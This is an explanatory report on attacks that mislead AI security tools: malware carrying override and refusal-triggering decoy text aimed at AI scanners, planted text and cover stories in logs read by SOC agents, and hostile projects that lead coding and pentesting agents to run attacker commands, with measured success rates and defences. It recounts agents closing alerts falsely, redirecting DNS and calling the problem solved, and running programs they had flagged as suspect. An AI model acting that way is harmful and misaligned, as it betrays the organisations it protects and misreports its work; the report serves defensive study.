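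Ashkenazy and Zini studied the product's inner workings, but an attacker with a copy of a detector can also use trial and error. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes attackers, linked to ransomware, who tested their malware on three virtual machines, one with Sophos's product, one with CrowdStrike's, and one with no protection for comparison. AI agents prepared and ran the experiments. The case shows that criminals now automate the search for changes that get a file past security products, although it isn't specifically about classifiers, because these products watch how programs behave as well as what they contain.

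Benchmarks made from a fixed collection of files don't measure resistance to such a search. A good score shows that a classifier recognises malware from the period when the files were collected. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026), which summarises a research paper, warns that tests based on last year's threats reward a model for memorising them.

A language model can work out what code is for and should give less weight to text that the program never uses, which might make it harder to fool in this way. But the same article explains that judging a program from its contents is still hard for these models, because a single program can exceed 40 GB and two steps that run one after the other may be far apart in the file. In one demonstration, a group of AI agents spent 46 minutes on a modest sample with no serious defences. Because a language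 model reads text, attackers also gain the option of addressing it in plain English.

### Skynet and the first attempts

The earliest known malware of this kind is FRUITSHELL, according to *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by Cisco's security research group Talos. FRUITSHELL is a short script, apparently from January 2025, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores when it runs the program. The comment tells AI tools that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, but no part of the script generates them. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers.

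In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a better-known sample to VirusTotal. Its author had apparently named it Skynet. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained a request for any AI model to forget its earlier instructions, behave as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the request and carried on with the analysis.

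Skynet looked more like an experiment than a finished weapon. For example, it collected private keys from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen. Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) calls it the first known malware to attempt this kind of evasion, though FRUITSHELL seems to be a few months older. One clumsy text failing against two models is weak evidence that the method doesn't work, and Check Point expected hundreds more attempts. Eli Smadja, who manages a research group there, told Dark Reading that the company did not expect either side to win decisively.

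### How often false assurances work

Fetterman examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected up to July 2026, and found that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Adding a comment to malware takes almost no effort, so even a much lower success rate might make it worthwhile for an attacker.

The results of a larger experiment were less favourable to attackers. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts full of notices telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate. *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes how Cloudflare's researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 requests in all.

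The seven models detected an average of 68% of the scripts with no notices, 67% with 20 notices per script and 75% with 1,000. Individual models varied much more. Detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices. Another cheap model improved from 65% to 91% with 1,000 notices because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. All the scripts were malicious or abusive, so these figures don't show how many harmless programs such a model would also flag.

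File size affected detection far more than the notices did. Without notices, the models caught nearly all the malicious scripts smaller than 500 KB but only 17.6% of those larger than 3 MB. Some large files exceeded what a model could read at once. In others, a few harmful lines were hard to find among so much ordinary code.

File size could explain most of one of Cloudflare's main findings, that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models detected 53% of scripts in that group, compared with 67% of unaltered scripts. But a few notices make up such a small share mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most large files even without notices. When Cloudflare grouped the scripts by size, adding 20 notices changed the detection rate by at most about seven percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

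With 1,000 notices, some of the most capable models also returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare considers this a significant risk for automated systems that wait for a clear verdict before blocking anything. These refusals were a side effect of notices meant to deceive the model, but Hades was designed to cause refusals.

### The Hades decoy

Hades spread through PyPI, the public registry of Python software, in packages used mainly in biology research and AI development. It stole passwords and keys from developers' computers and build pipelines. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of the main malware file, before the harmful code. The comment contained fake system instructions and material likely to break an AI provider's rules. SC Media reports that it included requests for help producing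 biological and nuclear weapons.

The Hades attackers wanted the model to refuse and stop before it reached the code underneath. Their text depends on the model's safeguards working, unlike Skynet's text, which could work only if the safeguards failed.

StepSecurity, which analysed the same campaign, instead describes the text as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists two versions of the malware file, and ESET, a Slovak security company, treats the two texts as separate finds.

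Socket's counts are easy to confuse because 37 is both its first count of malicious files on PyPI and its later count of affected packages there. On 7 June it reported 37 files from 19 PyPI packages. The next day it added 23 files, bringing the PyPI total to 60 files from 37 packages. Socket counted 471 files in the wider campaign, including 411 from 106 npm packages.

None of these totals counts the packages that carried the decoy. At least one of the 37 PyPI packages in the list contained only a loader, a small program that looks for the main malware file elsewhere, so it had no such file to hold the text. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports the decoy in only one package, gpsea. Several others contained the same malware, so the number on PyPI is probably between a handful and 36. At least one npm package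 in the campaign had a similar text.

### Which systems stopped

Socket did not name any product that the decoy had stopped, but it described the systems at risk as those that give the beginning of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted. The best test of particular models comes from the software security company JFrog and concerns the npm package, whose decoy was about classified documents on weapon systems. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them.

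| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every arrangement tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, called directly by a program | Blocked |
| Gemini, as a chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT | Identified the malware and the decoy |
| DeepSeek | Identified the malware and the decoy |
| Qwen, running on a local computer | Identified the malware and the decoy |

The Gemini results show that the model alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the blocked cases, the refusal came from a guardrail, a separate filter that checks a model's input and output. In some cases, Cohen saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail deleted the unfinished analysis and replaced it with a refusal.

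These results cover one file, with no count of repeated runs, and providers often adjust their filters. An informal test is consistent with them, however. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a user who gave the Hades file to Anthropic's Fable model and found that the chat paused. Tom's Hardware does not expect the trick to work widely, since companies that build malware scanners presumably configure their models for the job. A developer who asks a general-purpose assistant whether a new package is safe does not have that protection.

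Other attackers soon tried the same thing. ESET found a decoy request about nuclear weapons in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to download more malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) notes that the group had previously broken into organisations and passed access to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET did not report whether the decoy had stopped any scanner, but its presence suggests the group expected a scanner to examine the script.

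### When a refusal counts as a pass

If a chatbot refuses to discuss a file, the user can see the refusal and ask someone else. An automated scanner may treat the refusal as a clean result. Many programs use a model to list a file's problems and let the file through if the list is empty. If a refusal also produces an empty list, the program lets through a file that nobody has examined.

Suppose a model identifies 90% of malicious packages when it answers, but a decoy makes it refuse half the time. If the scanner counts refusals as passes, it catches only 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of malicious packages that carry the decoy. The model still recognises malware as well as before when it answers, but the scanner gets no verdict on half of these packages.

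Some people conclude from cases like this that strict refusals create blind spots. A filter that reacts to a subject such as nuclear weapons may do so regardless of who raised it or why. Scanners have to read files from strangers, so an attacker can stop a scanner from analysing a file by adding a paragraph on any subject that triggers an automatic block. The more reliable the block, the more reliably this works. Cohen argues forcefully that a year spent making a model more cautious can end up helping attackers. Defenders can exploit the same reaction by planting such text for an attacker's AI to read.

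The argument is right about filters that respond only to subject matter, but it doesn't show that a model must become more permissive to be a good scanner. ChatGPT read the whole file and reported the decoy, and it presumably also refuses to help people build weapons. A model can refuse such requests and still report that a file contains one. It is hard to build a filter that distinguishes these two tasks without creating a loophole, because someone seeking dangerous information could present the request as a file for analysis.

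Models that refuse questions about hacking also cause problems for security companies. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos said in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that a team responding to an incident can't have a model refusing to help. But Talos had found that attackers often got models to cooperate just by claiming to have permission. A provider could offer verified security companies a version with looser filters, but anyone who stole one of their keys could use it too.

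### Detection that does not depend on the model's answer

Defenders can avoid much of this problem without changing the model, because the decoy, a paragraph about weapons, affects only tools that read text for its meaning. Socket points out that older methods still detect Hades. Pattern-matching rules look for code sequences known from earlier malware, and other checks look for unusually random sections, which often contain scrambled code. Behavioural checks run the program in a sandbox and record what it does.

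Cohen lists several warning signs in the npm package that could be detected without AI. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and do not run, yet it started a program when installed. That program unpacked a large block of scrambled text and ran the result. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that additional layers of detection like these may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model.

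Attackers try to evade those layers too. Skynet checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, where analysts often test malware, and OSV records that the Hades malware contained code for detecting a sandbox. The Hades package without a main malware file could get past a scanner that expects the loader and the malware together. Using several methods helps because an attacker has to defeat all of them with the same file, and a trick that works on one may make another more likely to flag the file. For instance, few ordinary programs need code that checks for a sandbox.

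The decoy text can also expose the file as malware. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be in plain form for a language model to read it. A simple search would find copied text like the FRUITSHELL comment, but detection is less certain for new wording because a detector has to recognise the text's purpose. Legitimate AI software also contains instructions addressed to models, and Cloudflare warns that a careless check could flag this software by mistake.

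Another defence is to mark the file's contents as data, so that the model treats them only as evidence. As with other planted text, this may make the model less likely to obey a request like Skynet's, but it may not stop a decoy from setting off a guardrail that reacts to the subject of the whole input. Cohen notes that the decoy would set off such a guardrail wherever it appeared in the file.

A scanner can also remove comments before the model reads the code, as Cloudflare recommends. This would have removed the text Socket found in Hades, but not the text in Skynet, which was part of the program's data. Removing comments also destroys evidence, so a scanner should keep the original file for other checks.

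The most direct fix is to change how scanners handle refusals. Zscaler advises sending any file that a model refuses to analyse for further examination rather than clearing it, and ESET likewise says that missing output should trigger more checks. In the earlier example, a scanner that treated every refusal as an alarm would flag 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of packages carrying the decoy, compared with 90% without it, so attackers would do better to leave the decoy out.

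The drawback is more false alarms. If the model also refused 2% of harmless packages, a company that scanned 10,000 of them would have 200 extra packages to examine. False alarms would probably be more common in some fields, such as biology research, where legitimate software may well mention dangerous organisms. Many of the packages in the Hades campaign were for biology research.

An attacker could also exploit the extra work by uploading many harmless files containing decoys to give reviewers a long queue. ESET warns more generally that attackers may push AI agents towards steps that need human review and take advantage of the delay. A queue is dangerous mainly if people can install a package before reviewers have checked it. Zscaler recommends a waiting period before anyone installs a newly released package, which would give reviewers some time to reach the real malware.

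## How attackers mislead AI that reads logs and handles alerts

Text planted in malware reaches an AI scanner only if someone submits the file. Planting text in a log is easier, because a company's systems record what strangers send when they visit its website or try to log in.

### Why strangers can write in a company's logs

A web server adds a line to its log for each visit. The server fills in part of the line, such as the time and the network address the visit came from. The visitor's software supplies the rest, including the web address it asked for and the user agent, a short description of the browser. An attacker can replace that description with a sentence of their choice. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists several other fields that outsiders control, such as attempted usernames and the contents of web forms.

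Attackers can put text in logs through a failed login. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test on Windows, where the documented limit for usernames was 20 characters. The tester entered 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain name, and the record of the failed login kept all 240. Attackers can also use software errors, because programs often copy the input that caused an error into the error message, as Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack*. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that in cloud storage, whoever uploads or requests a file chooses the name that appears in the log.

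A SOC can't just delete these fields, because they often contain evidence of an attack. When someone attempts SQL injection through a web address, the log records the attempt, and the same request can also contain text meant for the AI that reads the log.

### One alert, from log to decision

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in a company's booking website. At 2:10 one morning, they send a request that copies customer records and has a sentence in its user agent field meant for AI tools. The server logs the whole request.

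When a detection rule raises an alert, the SOC's software gathers related log entries for a language model to read. If the software searches for entries that resemble the alert, the attacker's wording can affect which ones it finds. The model then writes a summary for the analyst on duty. The planted sentence could lead the model to leave out the theft, make it sound routine or name the wrong computer as the source.

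The model then decides whether the attack is real. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly with no further human review, so the planted sentence could end the investigation by causing that verdict. If the model decides that the attack is real, an agent chooses a response, such as blocking an address or disabling an account, and the planted sentence could direct that response at the wrong target.

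The log stays accurate, so an analyst who opened the original entry would see the request, the address it came from and the strange user agent. The attack works only if people or other software rely on the AI's interpretation of the entry.

### False verdicts and false actions

Planted text can lead an AI responder to a false verdict, which hides an intrusion, or to a false action, in which the responder does harm with its own powers. An AI that only gives opinions can still reach a false verdict, but a false action requires an agent that can act, for example by running commands, locking accounts or isolating computers. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could get a company to shut down its own healthy machines. In an industrial plant, the wrong response might disconnect a sensor or stop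 a controller.

One kind of false verdict identifies something harmless as a threat. In LevelBlue's Windows test, the AI summary listed a payroll computer as the source of failed logins that had come from another machine. An analyst who investigated the payroll computer would have had less time for the real attack, and an agent with the power to isolate computers might have disconnected that computer from the network.

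### Labels and summaries

Pandey and Bhujang measured false verdicts by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, then planted text in one field of every malicious entry. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four types of text:

- Direct override orders the model to ignore its instructions.
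- Persona hijack claims to come from someone in authority, such as a security manager.
- Context manipulation imitates the markers and notes of the SOC's own software.
- Obfuscated payload makes an order look like encoded data.

The tests covered each type on each task under four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each of the 48 combinations. Direct overrides never produced a false label, and obfuscated text failed on every task. The table gives success rates for the other two types. Under "fixed answers", the strongest defence on average, the model is told that log fields are untrusted, and its output is limited to a few prepared answers.

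| Task | Persona hijack, no defence | Persona hijack, fixed answers | Context manipulation, no defence | Context manipulation, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summary | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommended response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable task. A model that labels an entry only has to decide whether it shows an attack. A model that summarises it also has to choose what to mention and how serious to make it sound, so planted text has more to work on. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none of the summaries in the 96% condition explicitly labelled the attack benign. Most of them omitted it or played it down, which a check for false labels would miss. (The one example they print does contain such a label, so the count may be a little low.)

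Averaged over all tasks and attack types, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Two of the four types of attack text almost never worked, which lowers both averages. For the other two, the average fell from about 51% to 24%, which is a better guide to what a competent attacker could achieve.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested summaries in a setup closer to a working SOC, where software searches the logs first and gives the model only the entries that seem relevant. The researchers planted text in the logs to make the summary tell analysts to email the attacker. They tested five small open models on batches of 10, 50 or 100 logs, each containing one planted entry, several copies of it, or one worded to resemble a real security event. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

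Two of the nine conditions, both with ten logs, produced 290 of the 362 successes. A single planted entry succeeded 60.4% of the time, and the one resembling a security event succeeded 55.6% of the time. With 50 or 100 logs, no condition had a success rate above 14%. In two of these larger conditions, the search never found the planted entry, so they did not test the model's resistance. In three others, the model received the entry every time and almost always ignored it.

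Defenders can't rely on large batches for protection, because analysts usually narrow a search when they investigate something suspicious, and small organisations and quiet periods also produce small batches. The effect of batch size is also uncertain. In the six conditions with a stated retrieval rate, the search found the planted entry either every time or never, so the 250 runs in each condition may have repeated much the same search. Different logs might give a different pattern.

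### Why a simulated analyst predicted real models badly

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a mock analyst, a program that stands in for a language model so that other researchers can repeat the tests without paying for one. It decides each case with a repeatable calculation based on success rates from earlier research.

The mock analyst predicted that direct overrides, which order a model to ignore earlier instructions, would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model that labelled log entries. The real figure was 0%. These orders had worked well on the models in the earlier studies, but they are now a well-known target of safety training. For context manipulation in undefended summaries, the mock analyst predicted 95% and the measured figure was 96%, but its predictions overstated how much the defences would help. Across the three tasks, the correlation between its predictions and the real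 results was only 0.22 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A simulation of this kind can only reflect what its designers already believed about models, and those beliefs go out of date quickly. Results from real models also go out of date. The 96% that Pandey and Bhujang reported for gpt-4o-mini is weak evidence about the models companies are installing now, because gpt-4o-mini was almost two years old when they published.

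### Agents that repair cloud systems

Shah's LogJack experiment measured false actions by agents that read cloud logs and fix faults. Shah planted 32 texts in logs, error reports and similar records, and gave each to eight models five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Ten harmless records served as a comparison.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with harmless records | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
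|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless records, where no attacker was involved. Some of those records described repairs that someone had already completed, and an agent that repeats such steps is dangerous in any company. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with planted text, so its 15.6% rate isn't evidence of manipulation by itself. The 8.8% that matched the planted command exactly is better evidence.

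Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command and identified the attack in 72% of trials. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none when the records were harmless. Recognising an attack evidently didn't stop the agent from acting on a false diagnosis.

Attackers can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) caused errors on purpose so that an agent reading the logs would reach a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The agent might conclude, for instance, that installing an older version of a database would solve the problem, and the attacker could then exploit a known flaw in that version. The attacker needs access only to the target's public website, and can start the agent by sending enough bad requests to set off an alert. A person who has to approve the repair may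 well do so, because the attacker chooses one that looks normal.

Pasquini and colleagues stopped their own attacks by stripping the logs of text supplied by outsiders, and the agents did their ordinary work as well as before. But SOCs, unlike repair agents, often need that text, so they probably can't use this defence without losing evidence.

### Forensic tools connected to an agent

*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which Nakajima presented at Black Hat Asia in 2026, showed that one planted text could lead to either a false verdict or a false action. The test used an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that investigators use to examine computers across a network and, if they have permission, to run programs on them. The attacker already controlled one Windows computer and planted text in the settings of a scheduled task, a program set to run at a certain time. The agent read those settings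 during its investigation.

Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes. In "Hide", the agent reported finding no threat. In "Mislead", it reported a legitimate task as malicious. In "Exploit", it used Velociraptor to run the attacker's program with higher privileges and to reach a Linux computer. An attacker already on one machine could therefore use the investigation to get onto others.

Only "Hide" reports measured success rates, based on 800 trials with four models and four wordings of the analyst's request. When the analyst asked for a two-step review in a strict format, with reasons and a list of suspicious items, the attack failed every time against three models and succeeded 12% of the time against gpt-oss-120B. When the analyst casually asked for a quick look, it succeeded 98% of the time against Qwen3-235B, 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 74% against gpt-oss-120B and 0% against Gemini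 2.5 Flash. A slightly more formal request raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34%.

Limiting the agent to Velociraptor's ordinary investigator role stopped "Exploit" but not "Hide" or "Mislead". An agent can't investigate without permission to read evidence, and that permission is enough for it to reach a false verdict.

### Comparing models and defences

No model appears in more than one of these four experiments, and each experiment defines success differently, so the models can't be ranked together. Within each experiment, the models differed widely. In *The blind sentinel*, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B. Emerging Evaluations Project cautions that a low rate may just mean a model is bad at following instructions, which would also make it less useful.

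Results on strict answer formats seem to conflict. In Nakajima's test, a strict format nearly eliminated false verdicts. In Pandey and Bhujang's, marking the fields as untrusted cut persona hijacks of labels from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers raised the rate to 33%. One likely reason is that Nakajima's format made the model list its evidence, while the fixed answers only restricted its final answer. Nakajima's planted text also called for a particular sentence that didn't fit the format. An attacker who knew the format could write text to fit it, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

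Results for guardrails also conflict. In LogJack, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Koutidis and colleagues used a guardrail to raise detection of hostile log entries from 25% to 94.5%, though it typically added a 14-second delay. But they built their test entries from public collections of harmful requests, which look out of place in a log, whereas LogJack's texts mostly resembled repair notes that a cloud engineer might expect there.

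The simplest defence in LogJack was an instruction to report findings and not carry out repairs. It brought the rate at which models ran planted commands below 2% for every model except Llama. It suits companies that don't want the agent to repair anything, but it doesn't prevent false verdicts in the report.

### Cover stories

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment with much newer models. Canale built a simulated company based on Google's published descriptions of its systems and had two Gemini models decide which alerts to close. He instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Planted orders caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 to close none.

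Canale then had another model write cover stories, innocent explanations for suspicious activity, such as a claim that somebody had authorised the work. The attacking model saw only the verdict and could try again. Flash-lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks with no planted text. With cover stories, it dismissed 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight, so it missed about three quarters of the attacks in total. Gemini 4 dismissed four of 28 attacks without planted text and about four more, 17% of the rest, after a single attempt. Three further attempts got no others dismissed.

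Marking log fields as data doesn't stop a cover story, because a cover story is false evidence within the data, not an instruction. Fixed rules about which alerts the model could close reduced the rates to 30% for flash-lite and 8% for Gemini 4.

Real attackers would seldom see the AI's verdict, but they might infer it from whether the company cuts off their access, and they could rehearse the attack. Canale's figures suggest that a company using Gemini 4 might miss as many attacks because of the model's ordinary mistakes as because of planted text. This comparison is rough because it rests on eight cases in a simulation.

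### Deployed products and real intrusions

The four main experiments differ from deployed systems in ways that affect the rates. Pandey and Bhujang used artificial logs and a model with no tools. Shah's agents could issue any command, which many companies would not allow, so Shah describes the results as an upper bound for more restricted agents. The small models in *The blind sentinel* are much weaker than the leading ones, although some organisations run small models like these to keep security data in-house. Nakajima's test used a real forensic tool, but the attacker had already broken in.

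Researchers have also misled finished products. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that explains cloud logs. An attacker could put instructions in a request's user-agent header, and the assistant followed them when a customer asked about the logs. According to Tenable's advisory (2025), the customer had to open an extra panel to see the planted text. Google has fixed the flaw.

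Tenet, the company behind Agentjacking, demonstrated a false action in August 2026 with a technique it called "Ghostjacking". In one version, Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks a hostile request and logs it word for word, and an analyst then asks an agent to review the event. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* (2026) reports that the agent pointed the company's DNS settings, which direct visitors to its website, to the attacker's domain and then reported the problem as solved. The attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, though ten attempts give only a rough rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) adds that the test used the set-up Cloudflare recommends. The attacker's text got into the log because the firewall blocked the request, so the test shows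 that a false action can follow from a defence that worked.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were laboratory tests, and none of the studies above describes a real attacker hiding an intrusion with planted log text. But Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use the general method, indirect prompt injection, against AI agents, and some real malware already carries text aimed at AI scanners.

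A successful attack could easily go unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to recheck a closed alert. But the planted text stays in the log for as long as the company keeps it, so the company could search old logs for sentences addressed to an AI and check how its tools judged those entries. Cover stories would be much harder to find this way, because they look like the explanations real employees write.

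## How AI code reviewers and penetration testers are made to run hostile code

An attacker who targets a log-reading agent has to fit the planted text into something like a username or an error message. Attackers have much more room with AI code reviewers and penetration testers, because they can plant text anywhere in a software project or in any reply a server sends.

The work also makes hostile material look normal. An office assistant that found a computer command in a customer's letter would have some reason to be suspicious, but a security agent expects to find attack code. Many of these agents also have to run programs to do their jobs, so an attacker who plants text only has to change which program the agent runs, or on whose computer, rather than persuade it to take an unusual kind of action.

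### The CAI experiments

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open-source framework for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed how a hostile server could use such an agent to attack the person running it.

The agent first sent the server a routine query and received an ordinary reply. It then requested the full web page, which contained text that described a weakness and gave a command for exploiting it. The agent reported the weakness, examined the command and moved to run it less than 20 seconds after first contact. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer. The researchers intercepted it, so they showed that the agent decided to run the command but did not demonstrate the takeover. In another variant, the agent did send the server its settings, including a secret key.

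The agent noted that the command would connect back to the target. It had apparently identified what the command did, but not whose computer it would expose.

CAI already labelled server replies as data. The paper argues that this label backfired by making the planted text look trustworthy. That is possible, but showing it would require comparing runs with and without the label.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. They claim a 100% success rate because every variant worked at least once. Overall, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, or 91.4%, and the rate for different types of attack ranged from 70% to 100%. The 91.4% figure is the one to compare with success rates from other experiments. The agent's level of protection is unclear, since they describe the system as unprotected in some places and elsewhere mention guardrails that were already active.

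### The four-layer repair

Rynning, who works at Oracle, found the flaw and reported it. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, and so had an interest in showing that it could be repaired. The repair has four layers:

- Containers, a kind of sandbox, isolate the agent's tools from the rest of the computer.
- A filter checks web servers' replies for signs of injection and labels the rest as outside data.
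- Another check stops the agent from saving scripts that contain concealed commands.
- Further checks, some of which use AI, examine the text going into the model and the commands coming out.

With the repair in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added an average of 12.3 milliseconds and raised false alarms less than 0.1% of the time.

However, the repair was tested on the same 14 variants, and some of its filters look for patterns that appear in them. The result shows that the repair stops attacks its designers already knew about. The short delay suggests that simple pattern matching caught most of the attacks, because a call to a large language model normally takes much longer. An attacker could download CAI for free and keep rewording the text until it got through. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call such defences fragile and expect new model abilities to create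 ways around them.

A container should protect better against newly worded attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them. It limits what a hijacked agent can damage, but an attacker could still get any keys the agent holds inside it or escape through a flaw in the container software.

### Friendly Fire

CAI is a specialist tool, but many people use general coding agents for security work. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, without changing the library's own code. Then they asked the agent to test the copy's security. The added files presented a hostile program as part of the library's normal security checks, and the agent ran it.

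Both agents were in modes that approve most of their own commands, called auto mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. A classifier checks each proposed command, lets apparently safe ones through and stops for risky ones. The Hacker News points out that users had to switch these modes on at the time. The classifiers presumably let the program run because running a project's security checks is a reasonable step in a security review. Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt in May, when the maintainer of another library planted an instruction to delete code.

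Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models still ran the program, much as the cloud-repair agents in Shah's experiment noticed something wrong without acting on it.

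The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but gives no success rate, so nobody can say whether Friendly Fire is more or less reliable than the CAI attacks. The demonstration ended once the hostile program started, so it did not show the program escaping from a sandbox, gaining administrator rights or reaching other computers. Milanov and Khlaaf reasonably warn that an attacker could build on their work to escape a sandbox, citing flaws found in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026, but they did not test this.

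A real attacker would also have to get a tampered library to the agent, either by maintaining the library or through a supply-chain attack. Teams that check new library versions for this kind of tampering would be the most likely to ask an agent to examine a tampered one. The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used the method.

The AI Now Institute concludes that governments should reconsider the rush to use AI agents for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI disagrees and blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted material, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion better because it tested several models but only that setup.

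### How the companies responded

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' official programmes for reporting flaws. Neither company issued a specific patch at the time, and neither had replied to questions when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

A month later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) does not mention Friendly Fire, but it argues for letting a classifier approve commands. Users approve 97% of the requests Claude Code shows them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The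 testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that asking people to approve every command protects them poorly, but weaker evidence about Friendly Fire, where the command looked routine. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Ten repeats of one scenario also reveal less than ten different scenarios would. If the 72 scenarios were a random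 sample of attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with about 4% of similar attacks working.

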